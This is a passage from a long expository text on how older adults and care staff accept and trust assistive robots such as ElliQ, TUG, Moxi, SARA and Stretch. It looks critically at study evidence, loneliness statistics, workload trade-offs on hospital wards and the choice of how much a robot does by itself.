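Greg Olsen, who runs the Office for the Aging, said the programme had reduced loneliness by 95%. Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026) attributes a different result to Intuition Robotics, that 95% of participants reported less loneliness. If 100 people rate their loneliness at 8 out of 10 and 95 of them later rate it at 7, average loneliness has fallen by only about 12%. The company's version is easier to believe, because a 95% fall in the average would mean that loneliness had almost disappeared.

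Even that version doesn't show that ElliQ caused the change. Case managers ask about loneliness when deciding who gets a robot, so they tend to select people who are feeling particularly lonely, and some of those people would have felt better a month later anyway. The programme also gave them a case manager's attention and technical support. A comparison group on a waiting list would help separate the robot's effect from these other influences.

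The 30-day rule excludes people who gave up quickly. Four of the 21 Karotz households had left by the one-month interview, and a survey with this rule would have missed them. In the company's survey, 105 of the 278 people approached did not answer, and they had used the robot on fewer days than those who did. Including them could change the 80% who felt less lonely with ElliQ to anywhere from 50%, if none of the 105 felt less lonely, to about 87%, if all of them did.

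ElliQ also asks its users the survey questions itself. In the omelette experiment described earlier, people seemed willing to lie to a robot to spare its feelings, and some of ElliQ's users may do the same. A telephone interviewer or a postal form would have avoided this problem.

There is better evidence that some people keep using ElliQ. Respondents to the company's survey had been registered for more than nine months on average and had used the robot for about seven, well past the point at which Karotz lost its novelty. Individual use ranged from 18% of days to every day. Broadbent and colleagues do not report how many people sent the robot back, so the share of users who keep it is unknown. Users also do not pay for it, which makes it easier to keep a robot they rarely use.

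Broadbent and colleagues write that "trust" develops between a user and ElliQ, and that the frequency, variety, consistency and depth of their interactions can indicate how much trust there is. But these measures describe how someone uses ElliQ, which is different from how much they trust it. A lonely person may talk to ElliQ all day without depending on it for anything, and someone who trusts it completely with her medication may want nothing from it but two reminders a day.

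### Controlled trials, and the programme in 2026

Broadbent and colleagues call for randomised trials that compare social robots with other treatments for loneliness. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* is one such trial, conducted with older people living at home in Japan. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of a different care robot, in which 30 older people living alone had the robot and 30 did not. Loneliness, isolation and depression changed significantly more favourably in the group with the robot. This is encouraging for talking companions in general, but people in the comparison group knew they had missed out on a robot, and the study lasted only about as long as people's interest in Karotz did.

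Governments are providing ElliQ without waiting for a trial. New York was still supplying it free in August 2026. BriefGlance's *Washington Taps AI Companion to Bolster At-Home Medicaid Care* (2026) reports that Washington became the first state to offer such a device through Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. The article reports a 95% reduction in loneliness there too.

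In October 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch was recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with ElliQ for about eight weeks. Melissa Morrow, who leads the study, said, "If ElliQ doesn’t fit into someone’s life, that is a finding too." The announcement describes no comparison group, so the study will probably show more about how people use ElliQ than about its effect on loneliness. It will also end around the time the novelty may be wearing off. Calling participants four months later would show how many still use the robot.

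### Company that interrupts, and company that replaces

Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in New York State, has had ElliQ for about four years. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he felt "like a dummy" when he first talked to it but came to feel that somebody was living with him. He sometimes tells it to leave him alone for a while.

Other people are less patient with a robot that starts conversations. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites complaints that such robots talk too much, intrude, patronise people and threaten their independence. But by starting conversations, ElliQ also provides company for people who would not think to talk to a device. Broadbent and colleagues found it most suitable for people who live alone and do not consider themselves socially active, so a remark that one person welcomes can annoy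 another. Letting people control when the robot speaks probably helps. The Conversation's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026) reports that older people's acceptance of companion robots depends partly on whether they feel in control.

Martha Lipham, a wheelchair user in Elmira, likes ElliQ more than the people she plays bingo with, and told WAMC that she had skipped a bingo night to stay home and talk to it. ElliQ may have made her both less lonely and more isolated, because loneliness is a feeling about one's relationships and isolation is a lack of contact. In a survey that measured only loneliness, she would count as a success. Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness at Northwell Health, told WAMC that a robot could harm the social life of an extremely lonely person, who may already find it hard to seek people out.

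Another user, Rosemary Uzzo, instead found a Facebook group of ElliQ owners and planned to organise gatherings with them. In the company's survey, just over half of the people said that ElliQ helped them connect with others, while far more said it made them feel less lonely. So for many of them, the robot's own companionship was the main help.

### Affection for a lamp, a doll and a cartoon

Lipham told WAMC that she loved ElliQ and sometimes wondered whether it had feelings. The station reported that she was fairly sure it loved her too. The programme excludes people with dementia, and ElliQ looks like a lamp, so a person can come to believe this without having dementia and without the robot looking lifelike.

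Skuler says he wants no confusion about what ElliQ is, and that it reminds people it is a robot when they become too affectionate. If a user tells ElliQ that she loves it, it may thank her and add that her words make its processor overheat. The word "processor" identifies ElliQ as a machine, but the joke also suggests that her love affects it. A user who hopes that ElliQ cares about her could easily take the joke as a shy way of saying that it does.

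Hyodol, a talking doll distributed to older people in South Korea, looks like a small child, which makes it easier to mistake for a real one. A user with dementia might worry about leaving it alone or try to feed it, as some residents of the Canadian care home did with a robotic animal. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes an analysis that divided Hyodol's users into three types by how they engaged with it. Loneliness and depression fell in some of these groups, but not significantly. Loneliness and depression scores would not show whether a user was fond of the doll or believed she was bringing up a grandchild, which a carer needs to know when deciding whether to take it away for repair.

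A Singapore study looked at human likeness directly, but in a chatbot, not a robot. According to Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026), researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design had 140 people aged 60 to 89 talk to Ami Chat, which appears on a screen as a friendly cartoon Singaporean woman. It listens, speaks in short colloquial phrases and has large buttons. They then asked the participants about the chatbot and whether they would use one in daily life.

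People were more willing to use the chatbot if they felt confident operating it, found its responses genuine and felt that the conversation went both ways, as with a friend. They were less willing if it seemed human. Yow Wei Quin, who led the study, concluded that people may want chatbots that interact well but not ones that "pretend to be people".

However, everyone in the study met the same cartoon woman, so the researchers compared people's perceptions of her rather than more and less human chatbots. People who dislike the idea of talking to a machine may notice its human features more because those features make them uneasy, in which case a plainer design would not win them over. The study also measured intention to use, which in the Karotz homes was a poor predictor of use in the sixth month. Its most useful result for designers may be that responsiveness and human likeness were related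 to acceptance in opposite ways, because many designers try to achieve responsiveness by adding human likeness.

### Fluent speech as a false cue

Ami Chat runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce its own answers and can reply smoothly to almost anything. Older companions mostly chose from prewritten phrases. When a person asked for something outside the script, the device said it didn't understand or gave an obviously wrong reply, so the person learned what it couldn't do.

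Suppose Maria has an older talking companion. It replies smoothly to 95% of the requests it can carry out and to only 10% of those it can't. She asks for something new, with no idea whether the device can do it, so she puts the chance at 50%. It replies smoothly. She should now put the chance at

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) = 90%.

Now a language model does the talking, and the device replies smoothly to 99% of the requests it can fulfill and 99% of those it can't. The same calculation gives 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.99) = 50%, so she can't tell from a smooth reply whether the device can do what she asked. If she keeps judging it by how it talks, which was reasonable before and still is with people, she will overtrust it by 40 percentage points.

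A user may be right to trust much of what the language model tells her, and it may explain her tablets clearly and correctly. She is likely to expect too much of the device itself, including how far away its microphone can hear her, whether a reminder will sound if the Wi-Fi fails, and whom it can call. Fortune reported in 2023 that when one New York user fell in her TV room, ElliQ heard her and rang her neighbour and then her daughter. But ElliQ can't follow its owner to the bathroom, and Hoodline notes that its maker says it is not a medical device and does not automatically summon emergency services. People who hear about the New York fall could still mistake it for an alarm.

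Sympathetic remarks can mislead in a similar way. *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* cites a review which found that systems that detect emotion from faces performed worst on older faces and were least reliable at recognising anger and neutral expressions. If a companion with such a system gently asked Maria why she was upset, it would seem to have noticed something, when it might only have misread her neutral expression.

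Some companions with a language model still talk awkwardly. *A scoping review of generative AI* also covers interviews about one such robot with 17 people in London and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka. They liked the idea of its company but had concerns about slow replies, turn-taking and shallow conversation. These faults may at least remind people that they are talking to a machine. As engineers remove them, companions will need other ways to show what they can't do. The language model could help by explaining a limit in plain words at the right moment. If Maria said she felt dizzy, the companion could tell her that it can't call an ambulance and offer to ring her daughter.

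### Trust in the maker

Maria can find out for herself whether she enjoys talking with a companion robot, but she can't find out where her conversations go. The robot's trustworthiness depends partly on how the company behaves, and even enjoying the robot for a long time gives her little evidence about that.

Intuition Robotics told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it encrypts users' information, stores identifying details separately and will never sell customers' data. Users can ask ElliQ to forget something or ask the company to delete their data. Broadbent and colleagues add that the programmes they studied collected all usage and interaction data for research and product improvement, and that the terms of service include consent to share data with partners. The company has also designed a weekly report on a user's activity that she can share with her doctor. None of this contradicts the promise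 not to sell data, but a person who heard only the promise might be surprised by the rest. (Some home robots also let a remote operator see into the home, which a later section covers.)

The company also updates ElliQ's software every three or four weeks, so someone who has used the robot for a year has been through about 15 versions. An update can fix a fault, but it can also change a way of speaking that the user had grown fond of, and what she has learned about how the robot behaves may no longer be true.

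People can also lose a companion robot because its maker closes. Owners of Jibo, a tabletop robot for the home, learned in 2019 that the servers it depended on would shut down. In December 2024 the maker of Moxie, a talking robot for children, announced that it was closing and that the robot would lose its main functions. If a company has a 10% chance of closing in any year, its customers have a 41% chance of losing the service within five years. Renting limits how much money a person can lose, but she still loses a robot she may be attached to. Before giving someone a companion robot for loneliness, a public agency could require the maker to guarantee either a notice period before a shutdown or a basic mode that works without the company's servers.

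A user may also die while the robot still works. Sweatman (2026), in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*, describes research by Clara Xie, a doctoral student who is asking older people what should happen to a companion robot, and to the secrets and personal data it holds, when its owner dies. "We don't know the answers," Xie said. Resetting the robot for its next user protects the previous user's privacy only if the company also deletes its own copies of the data. But ElliQ can record people's memories of their lives, and a family may want to keep those. Maria might want the company to give her daughter the stories about her childhood and delete the record of what she said at three in the morning, but she would have to tell the company while she is alive.

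## The hospital delivery robot: accepted on one ward, resented on another

Hospital staff can seldom silence a delivery robot or send it back, as someone tired of ElliQ can, because somebody else bought it. They may also do much of the work of running it while other people get most of the benefit. Whether they accept it depends partly on the robot and partly on how it affects their work.

### One robot, two kinds of ward

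TUG, a box-shaped delivery robot made by Aethon, finds its own way along corridors and into lifts, and announces when it has arrived with a delivery. In *Robots in Organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) studied how staff in one hospital responded to such a robot. Their study was an ethnography, so they collected evidence from people at their ordinary work instead of staging an experiment. According to Ohneberg, Stöbich and colleagues (2023), in *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, Mutlu and Forlizzi used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build explanations from what they find in the field rather than starting from a hypothesis.

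Mutlu and Forlizzi compared medical units, including a cancer ward, with post-partum units, where women recover after giving birth. One worker on a post-partum unit called the robot "a delight" and another called it "my buddy", according to *How do people react to a robot colleague?* Staff on the cancer ward found it extremely annoying. Forlizzi told Scienceline (*Artificial emotional intelligence*, 2013) that the cancer ward staff kicked and cursed at the robot, while the post-partum staff decorated it and sang to it.

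Both groups had the same machine, so its looks or voice alone can't explain why only one group liked it. Its design still mattered, since a feature that is harmless on one ward can be a nuisance on another. TUG could not detect whether it had arrived at a convenient time, and convenient times were probably rarer on a cancer ward. A robot that gets stuck behind abandoned trolleys is also less reliable on a cluttered ward, so TUG may really have worked worse for the medical staff.

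### Why the medical units resented it

Interruptions were one cause of the resentment. Mutlu and Forlizzi found that medical staff had little tolerance for them, and that the robot seemed to burden these staff more than it helped them. A nurse who stops checking a dose to deal with a delivery has to find her place again.

A robot could make up for this by saving her some walking, but it doesn't always. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) cites a seven-month field study on a nuclear medicine ward, where a delivery robot and a communication app had no direct effect on how far nurses walked or how stressed they were. Nurses did feel more stressed and interrupted when they made more walks. Fewer walks might therefore help, although busy days could cause both the walking and the stress.

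Ohneberg and colleagues report that equipment in the medical ward's corridors got in the robot's way, and that the robot collided with staff, patients and visitors. Staff on the obstetrics ward had fewer such complaints. But nurses on both wards disliked it when the robot stopped in a corridor for several minutes, because it might block the way in an emergency.

The work on the medical ward was also more urgent and more emotionally demanding. Nurses there were particularly close to their patients because of the illnesses they were treating, and they worked amid noise and stress. Attending to the robot took their attention away from seriously ill patients.

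Boinot's *A robot as a co-worker?* points to a simpler difference: who loaded the linen. On the post-natal unit, a maintenance worker who did not have to move patients was always there to load it. Staff on the cancer unit had to fit the robot in around emergencies and several other tasks.

These differences all occurred together, so the study can't show how much each contributed. Giving the cancer ward its own linen loader for a month would have helped separate the effect of staffing from the effects of the other differences. The findings also may not hold at other hospitals. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) warns against applying results from one hospital to another unless the workflow and resources are comparable.

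Aethon used the findings to improve the robot, according to *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (University of Wisconsin–Madison). A redesign could make its arrivals less intrusive, perhaps by sending a phone message instead of making a spoken announcement, but the cancer ward would still need someone with time to load the linen.

### Whose minutes the robot saves

A delivery robot can save a hospital time overall while adding work for ward staff. Suppose each delivery saves a porter a ten-minute walk, but ward staff now spend two minutes unloading what the porter used to put away. On a busy ward, they also lose four minutes getting back to the task they interrupted.

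| Minutes gained or lost per delivery | Calm ward | Busy ward |
|---|---|---|
| Porter's walk | +10 | +10 |
| Unloading by ward staff | −2 | −2 |
| Getting back to an interrupted task | 0 | −4 |
| Total for the hospital | +8 | +4 |
| Total for ward staff | −2 | −6 |

With ten deliveries a day, the calm ward loses 20 minutes and the busy ward loses an hour. The hospital gains on both wards, so its managers have a reason to keep the robot, but the busy ward's nurses have a reason to resent it. Making the robot more reliable would not settle the disagreement, because the busy ward would lose that hour even if the robot never failed.

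Ohneberg and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, in which a robot delivered medicines to an intensive care unit. The new delivery process gave nurses extra tasks, and they became less willing to accept the robot. Its breakdowns then caused delays and additional deliveries.

Newer robots still need a lot of help. In *Nurses' Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care* (2026), the person playing the nurse chose a room in an app, typed a list of items, put them on the robot's tray and started the delivery on its touch screen. The person playing the patient only had to confirm and take the items. A nurse might find it quicker to carry a single glass of water herself. The robot is more likely to save her time if she can load drinks for several rooms at once.

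Hospitals disagree about whether Moxi, a delivery robot with an arm and locked drawers, is worth having. Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles reports that its Moxi robots saved clinical teams nearly 300 miles of walking in their first six weeks. That is about seven miles a day, or roughly two and a half hours of walking, shared among everyone who used the robots. The figure leaves out any time staff spent requesting, loading and unloading them. *A State Based Dispatch Controller* argues that hospitals should consider when robots free up staff during the working day, not just how many trips the robots make. Ten free minutes in the middle of a drug round may be more useful than thirty minutes split into short intervals.

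MultiCare, a group of hospitals in Washington State, began introducing 14 Moxi robots in 2023 and had suspended the programme by 2025. Nurses said the robots were annoying and got in the way, and managers decided they made no financial sense, according to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* reports that Moxi robots in Seattle-area hospitals got lost in corridors and stuck at lifts, and that the maker's new owner expects to earn $200,000 to $400,000 a year from each hospital. If the robots saved walking time at the same rate as in Cedars-Sinai's first six weeks, a hospital paying $200,000 a year would spend about $230 for each hour saved. That estimate is crude, because use may grow after the first weeks and the robots may bring other savings, but it suggests why the finances could look poor.

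### A care home that tried three robots

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home that he calls Sakura. It had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. Wright reports in a 2019 article that more than half used wheelchairs. He first watched how staff worked without robots. The home then tried a lifting robot called Hug, a humanoid robot called Pepper that helped with recreation, and a robot seal called PARO. The trials lasted six weeks, according to Anne Allison's review of Wright's book, *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023).

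The care workers rejected Hug perhaps more than either of the other two robots, Wright says in a conversation with fellow anthropologist Danely in *Relatives and Robots*, although it had looked like the easiest to accept. Over 80% of the workers reported back pain, and together they lifted residents about 400 times a day. But they wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that using a robot meant moving a resident "like a piece of luggage".

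This is surprising, because care staff usually say they want robots for lifting. Trainum, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities*, reviewed 15 studies of what nursing staff wanted from robots that had not yet been developed. Staff wanted help with physically demanding work and had mixed feelings about robots for social tasks. But they were imagining a robot and did not have to fetch one from a cupboard while a resident waited. Similarly, people surveyed before the Hobbit trial wanted functions that few participants later used.

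All three robots at Sakura created work. "The care robots themselves required care," Wright wrote in an article that Asian Robotics Review quotes. Staff had to move them, clean them, start them up, put them away, watch them in use and repeatedly explain them to residents. Wright argues that this deskilled the job, because staff spent time handling machines instead of talking with residents and building relationships. Pepper was also not very adaptable. The manager had hoped it would sing local songs, but the home could not choose the songs on the trial model.

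Sakura's manager decided that none of the robots had saved enough time and kept none of them. Some residents had not minded the robots or had welcomed them, particularly PARO. Those who objected were mostly staff.

The staff were not against technology in general. They used tablets for their records, and the home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners. Wright argues that staff accepted the vacuum cleaners because they did a job the care workers did not want. But the vacuum cleaners also never touched a resident, so the example doesn't show whether staff had objected more to the extra work or to the loss of human touch.

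Six weeks may have been too short for a fair trial. Suppose a robot adds 15 minutes a day to staff's work for six weeks while they learn to use it, then saves them 10 minutes a day. It would need another nine weeks to make up the lost time, so a six-week trial would show only the loss. However, Wright also interviewed people at several Japanese homes that had bought care robots, and found substantial evidence that staff and residents had mostly stopped using them within a few months. Allison's review cites a 2019 study that found only about 10% of Japan's more than 9,000 eldercare facilities had introduced any care robot.

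### SARA and the fear of replacement

Staff who worked with a robot called SARA were more positive. They push SARA to wherever they want it, and it plays music and personalised videos, runs quizzes and demonstrates exercises. For *Healthcare professionals' experiences with the SARA robot in long-term care*, Zuurbier and Smaling (2025) interviewed seven people at two Dutch organisations, one for people with dementia and one for people with intellectual disabilities.

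Some of them said SARA saved time and energy once they were used to it, and all seven thought it could in future. It also let them offer things they otherwise had no time for, such as the daily exercises a physiotherapist had recommended. In the dementia organisation, one resident who used to complain during her morning wash sang along to her favourite songs while staff washed her. The worker who fetched the robot also had an easier morning, and so benefited more from it than nurses on TUG's busiest wards did from TUG.

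Opinions of SARA improved over time, which interviewees attributed to enthusiastic colleagues and the supplier's help when something went wrong. Enthusiasm can persuade people to try a robot, but if one keen colleague does all the charging and programming, the others may not realise how much work it takes until she is away. Interviewees did complain that setting up personalised content took too long.

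An interviewee at the disability organisation said that some colleagues were afraid SARA would replace them. Zuurbier and Smaling report that nobody expressed this fear after working with the robot, and suggest that it comes more from unfamiliarity than from experience. That is plausible, since staff who work with SARA learn that it can't wash or dress a resident. But the evidence is one person's account of her colleagues, in an organisation that had kept the robot.

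Staff who know a robot's limits can also be right to worry about jobs. A manager at a San Francisco hospital with a fleet of TUGs said nobody had lost a job to the robots, but that they had let him hire about 30 fewer people. A porter there could trust the robots' driving completely and still have doubts about his employer's plans. In Lee and See's terms, he would trust the robots' performance but distrust their purpose.

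The seven interviews probably give a favourable picture of SARA. The researchers reached one organisation through the robot's supplier. Three of the interviewees were a director, a team manager and an innovation expert, who may have had more reason to want the project to succeed than a carer on a night shift.

### The resident's trust and the worker's

The care worker operating Hug needs more from it than the resident it lifts. Both need it not to drop the resident, and the worker may be blamed if it does. The worker also needs it to be charged, nearby and quick enough that the next resident isn't left waiting. The resident could therefore be right to trust Hug even if the worker is right to leave it in the cupboard.

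Surveying only one group of people who encounter a robot can easily give a misleading picture of its acceptance. Norwegian SciTech News' *An automated box on wheels* (2021) describes a Norwegian hospital's transport robots, which spoke in a strong local dialect. People found them pushy, a little rude and funny, and children at the hospital's school were assigned to find and identify them. The children didn't have to load trolleys, so their affection for the robots shows little about how the robots affected the staff's work.

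Sometimes the resident refuses the robot. A manager at the Dutch disability organisation described a resident who would not exercise with SARA and told staff to come themselves: "You must work for your money." The manager hoped to save her staff's time, but the resident wanted them to spend that time with residents.

A robot has an easier start when it helps both families and staff. *Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction With a Socially Assistive Robot in Pediatric Health Care* (2026) describes focus groups with 12 staff at a children's hospital. Staff accepted the robot when it had a concrete, visible job, and the job they mentioned most was showing families the way. A parent with two children found the right room without a staff member having to leave her work area to take them there. The staff were judging only a pilot, so they may not have seen much of the upkeep.

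### Is training enough?

SARA's users named good training as one of the most important conditions for success, along with motivated staff and support from the supplier. Training can teach people what a robot is bad at, shorten the time they spend operating it and calm some of their fears. But the SARA interviews give little reason to think that training alone makes people accept a robot.

The disability organisation reported that staff had received no training from the supplier or their employer. But its three interviewees gave SARA an average satisfaction score of 7.3 out of 10, against 6.4 from the four at the dementia organisation, who did not report this problem. Two of the three were managers, which may explain the difference. Across all seven people, the correlation between satisfaction and usability scores was almost exactly zero. The least satisfied person, who gave SARA 5, gave it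 the second-highest usability score. Seven people are too few to be conclusive, but their scores fit a common situation in which someone knows how to use a device and doesn't think much of it. Staff at the dementia organisation said they had lost motivation because the robot was improving so slowly, a problem that training could not have fixed.

Broader evidence also suggests that training alone is not enough. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* (2024), a review of 40 studies of robots in hospitals, identified seven kinds of barrier. One was a lack of knowledge, awareness and support; others included poor fit with the workflow, too little effect on care and staff's loss of control. Georgadarellis and colleagues (2026) watched nurses at work in emergency, intensive care and other units for *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*. They concluded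 that robots currently suit background jobs best, and that wider use will require continuing support from the organisation and designs that fit clinical work.

Some of that support is physical. ChristianaCare's *Charting nurse led innovation* describes a three-year pilot led by nurses, so staff had a say from the beginning. Even so, the hospital found that infrastructure could determine whether the project succeeded. It also had only three robots for more than 80 inpatient units, so many nurses would have had little chance to use what they had learned.

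Training can even make people less willing to use a robot, with good reason. A nurse who understands how long a delivery takes may see more clearly that walking is faster. She would then use the robot less often, although her trust in it would be better calibrated.

In the earlier example, training might cut the unloading time from two minutes to one, which would reduce the time lost on the busy ward from an hour a day to 50 minutes. If a support worker met the robot instead, as on the post-natal unit, the nurses would save the whole hour and the support worker would spend 20 minutes a day unloading.

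## Stretch, feeding arms and NEO: how much a home robot should do by itself

A private home has no support worker to help with the robot, so someone who lives there has to charge it, free it when it gets stuck and keep the floor clear. A more autonomous robot would spare people some of this work but would also make more of the decisions. How much people want it to decide seems to depend on what they need help with.

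### A couple and their coat hanger

*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes how Brian and Brenda Marquis of Durham, New Hampshire, live with a Stretch 4, a wheeled robot they call Robbie. Brian, 59, has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. His wife Brenda, also 59, looks after him and uses a motorised wheelchair.

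Several times a day, Robbie rolls into the living room and prompts Brian to do things like eat lunch or drink water. It asks whether he wants to exercise and, if he says yes, plays a workout video on its screen. It waits until he has gone into the bathroom before reminding him to wash. Brian says this "kind of set me free".

Brenda had first written to the University of New Hampshire for advice about robot dogs. Momotaz Begum, the computer scientist who received her email, told O'Brien that many older people in her lab's focus groups also preferred pet-like robots. They said Stretch looked like a coat hanger. Begum's team later concluded that "the look doesn't matter".

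Brenda says the robot saves her hours of work a day, and she can now go to a mahjong game because "Robbie's gonna take care of him". That is a lot of trust to place in a robot that mostly gives prompts. Her trust may be well calibrated if the worst that is likely to happen while Brian is alone for the afternoon is that he misses lunch, but if he might fall or leave a pan on the stove, a record of well-timed lunch reminders is little evidence that he is safe.

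### Fifteen months in five homes

*Systematic Co-Design of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Innovations for Healthy Aging* (Arthanat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on five other couples who tried an earlier model, Stretch 3. The researchers combined the robot with cameras and sensors around the home. A planning program uses the sensor data to work out where each person is, and sends the robot to play a message or video when a task on the couple's list is due.

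*Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care* (Downs, 2026), a student thesis from the same project, gives an example. If the person with dementia stands at the microwave longer than a set time, which suggests confusion, the robot drives over and plays a video on how to use the microwave.

At first, the robot got stuck on rugs, ran into things and sometimes failed to dock. In one home, the robot could not find its way after housekeeping staff moved the furniture. Some caregivers said they had to "baby-sit" it. Arthanat and colleagues improved its navigation and docking during the trial, but they do not report how often it completed any task.

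The university's accounts differ in tone. UNH (2026) reports that the system needs no daily maintenance and that participants praised its reliability. Ten months earlier, in Sanborn (2025), *UNH’s Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*, Begum called it "a research prototype maintained by graduate students". Both descriptions could be accurate, since the robot improved and a system can run for days without attention while experts monitor it remotely. Neither account shows how it would perform for a family that bought one and had no laboratory to call for help.

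To judge whether the robot helped, caregivers set goals and rated how far the couple had met each one, from −2 (much worse than expected) to +2 (much better). A standard formula combines the ratings:

score = 50 + 10 Σ*wX* / √(0.7 Σ*w*² + 0.3(Σ*w*)²).

Here *X* is the rating for a goal and *w* is its weight. A couple who met every goal exactly as expected would score 50. If the weight is the goal's importance multiplied by its difficulty, which is the usual method, the published ratings give these scores:

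| Couple's ages | Condition | Months with the robot | Goal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 and 88 | Moderate Alzheimer's disease | 4 | 58 |
| 65 and 63 | Mild Alzheimer's disease | 6 | 70 |
| 78 and 73 | Severe dementia | 2 | 75 |
| 82 and 80 | Moderate Alzheimer's disease | 1 | Not scored |
| 78 and 77 | No dementia | 2 | Not scored |

All three scores are above 50, but caregivers set their goals after they had seen what the robot could do. For the oldest couple, the team also lowered the target for an activity from three or four days a week to one, which raised the score without any extra activity. The highest score is based on only two goals. One was that a person at high risk of falling would not get out of bed alone. The robot detected two attempts to do so, but Arthanat and colleagues do not say how many false alarms it raised.

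Some of the improvement came from the researchers, not the robot. The caregiver in the oldest couple often watched the robot give a reminder and did not act on it. Compliance improved after the researchers explained that they wanted the care to happen and were not just testing the robot. Salem's participants may have complied with a faulty robot for a similar reason.

A goal can also get a high score even though the person no longer wants the reminder. Sanborn describes a participant who asked for a daily reminder to wear the right shoes on walks, then found it intrusive because he already knew what to wear. Only the second couple's published goals include dressing properly for walks, and they gave that goal the top rating of +2. If he was part of that couple, the top rating went to a goal whose reminder he found intrusive.

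The interviews are better evidence about trust. The caregiver in the second couple, who had the robot the longest, said, "I don't expect to leave him with the robot for three days." Arthanat and colleagues found that caregivers trusted it for selected tasks or limited periods, a pattern Lee and See call specificity. Downs found that caregivers in two homes felt less burdened, but the goals she lists match those of the first two couples, so her thesis probably covers the same homes.

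All five couples had volunteered because they were interested in robots, and none used the robot's arm for the services in the trial, so we can't tell from it whether people like Hobbit's users would rely on a better arm. The trial suggests that a tall, narrow robot that mainly carries a screen from room to room can be useful to someone who forgets what to do next.

### Who decides, and who has to act

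A robot's *level of autonomy* is how much it does without human input. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* (2025) describes two arrangements between full control by the user and full control by the robot. In one, the robot suggests an action and acts only if the user agrees. In the other, it announces its next action and goes ahead unless the user objects.

Suppose Maria's robot can bring her a glass of water:

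| Arrangement | How the water arrives | If Maria does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Maria steers | She moves the arm to the glass with a controller | No water |
| Maria commands | She asks for water and the robot fetches it | No water |
| The robot suggests | It offers water and fetches it if she agrees | No water |
| The robot announces | It says it is fetching water, and she can stop it | Water |
| The robot decides | It brings water when the program considers it time | Water |

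The last column shows why autonomy suits some people better than others. Brian Marquis can wash and exercise, but he doesn't remember to start, so a robot that waited for his command wouldn't help him. Robbie comes out by itself and asks whether he wants to exercise, so he doesn't have to remember but can still say no.

Someone who can't move her arms but still thinks clearly knows when she wants water and needs a robot to move the glass. If the robot also decides when she drinks, it takes over a decision she can still make.

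The review also describes an experiment by Olatunji and colleagues in which older adults used a robot at two levels of autonomy. They could complete the tasks at both levels, and generally preferred the one that kept them actively involved. Autonomy can also be hard to achieve. In the *Co-STAR* trial, a robot led people with dementia through mental exercises by itself, but family members often had to help start the sessions.

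### People who control the robot themselves

Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia, has operated a Stretch in his home in California. *Robots for Humanity* (Ranganeni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes three one-week sessions in which he used it for daily activities, chores and socialising. An occupational therapist helped, and the researchers revised the controls in response to Evans's comments. He controlled the robot by *teleoperation*, meaning from a distance, although here the operator was also the person the robot was helping.

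Ranganeni and colleagues conclude that teleoperation works and meets users' wish to stay in control. Henry Evans and his wife Jane co-wrote the paper, as did Aaron Edsinger, chief executive of Hello Robot, which makes Stretch. The sessions show that a skilled and motivated user can do a range of things with the robot, but not how many other people would want to learn to use it.

Eating is a harder test, because a feeding robot brings a fork to somebody's face. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) studied what people with limited mobility wanted from a feeding robot. The robot has to choose how to pick up a piece of food, when to bring it to the mouth and how to transfer it. Each choice can go wrong, and people differ in their preferences and impairments.

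The participants did not prefer a partly autonomous robot to one with little autonomy, though this does not show that they wanted as little autonomy as possible. They preferred to control the robot by voice when eating alone and through a web page when eating with others, presumably because talking to a robot interrupts a conversation.

Satisfaction also did not match performance in an earlier pilot with people who had spinal cord injuries. Over three weeks, some controlled a robot arm manually and others supervised it while it worked autonomously. The autonomous mode was more efficient and its results varied less, but the people who used it were no more satisfied.

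Most research on feeding robots still takes place in laboratories. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes a few exceptions, which have given good results for safety and comfort. Cost, complexity and limited adaptability remain obstacles. In one project, five users with motor impairments and a community researcher (a disabled person who works with the team) used a robot to feed themselves meals of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. A community researcher also ate ten meals with the robot over five days at home. Being able to change how much the robot did by itself helped people recover when something unexpected happened. Another team consulted 21 disabled people about their needs, then tested a robot for five days with two community researchers at home.

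These deployments involved very few people, often ones who knew the system well, so we can't learn much from them about how many others would keep using a feeding arm. They are more useful for showing how much individuals differ. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a robot that picks up fruit by itself, moves it to a waiting position, and uses data from wearable sensors to predict when the person is ready for a bite. A setting from 1 to 5 controls how assertively it acts on the prediction. In the home test, one user chose 1, the least assertive, and the other, a 48-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis, chose 5. She had tried three settings, but the first user had tried only setting 1, so that choice is weaker evidence of a preference.

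Such a system removes the need to give a command for each bite, but the person still has to behave in ways the program was designed to handle. During an earlier phase of the research, people opened their mouths as the fork approached, as anyone would, and accidentally made the robot stop. With a button, they would at least have known which action counted as a signal.

### Why a slower robot can be better

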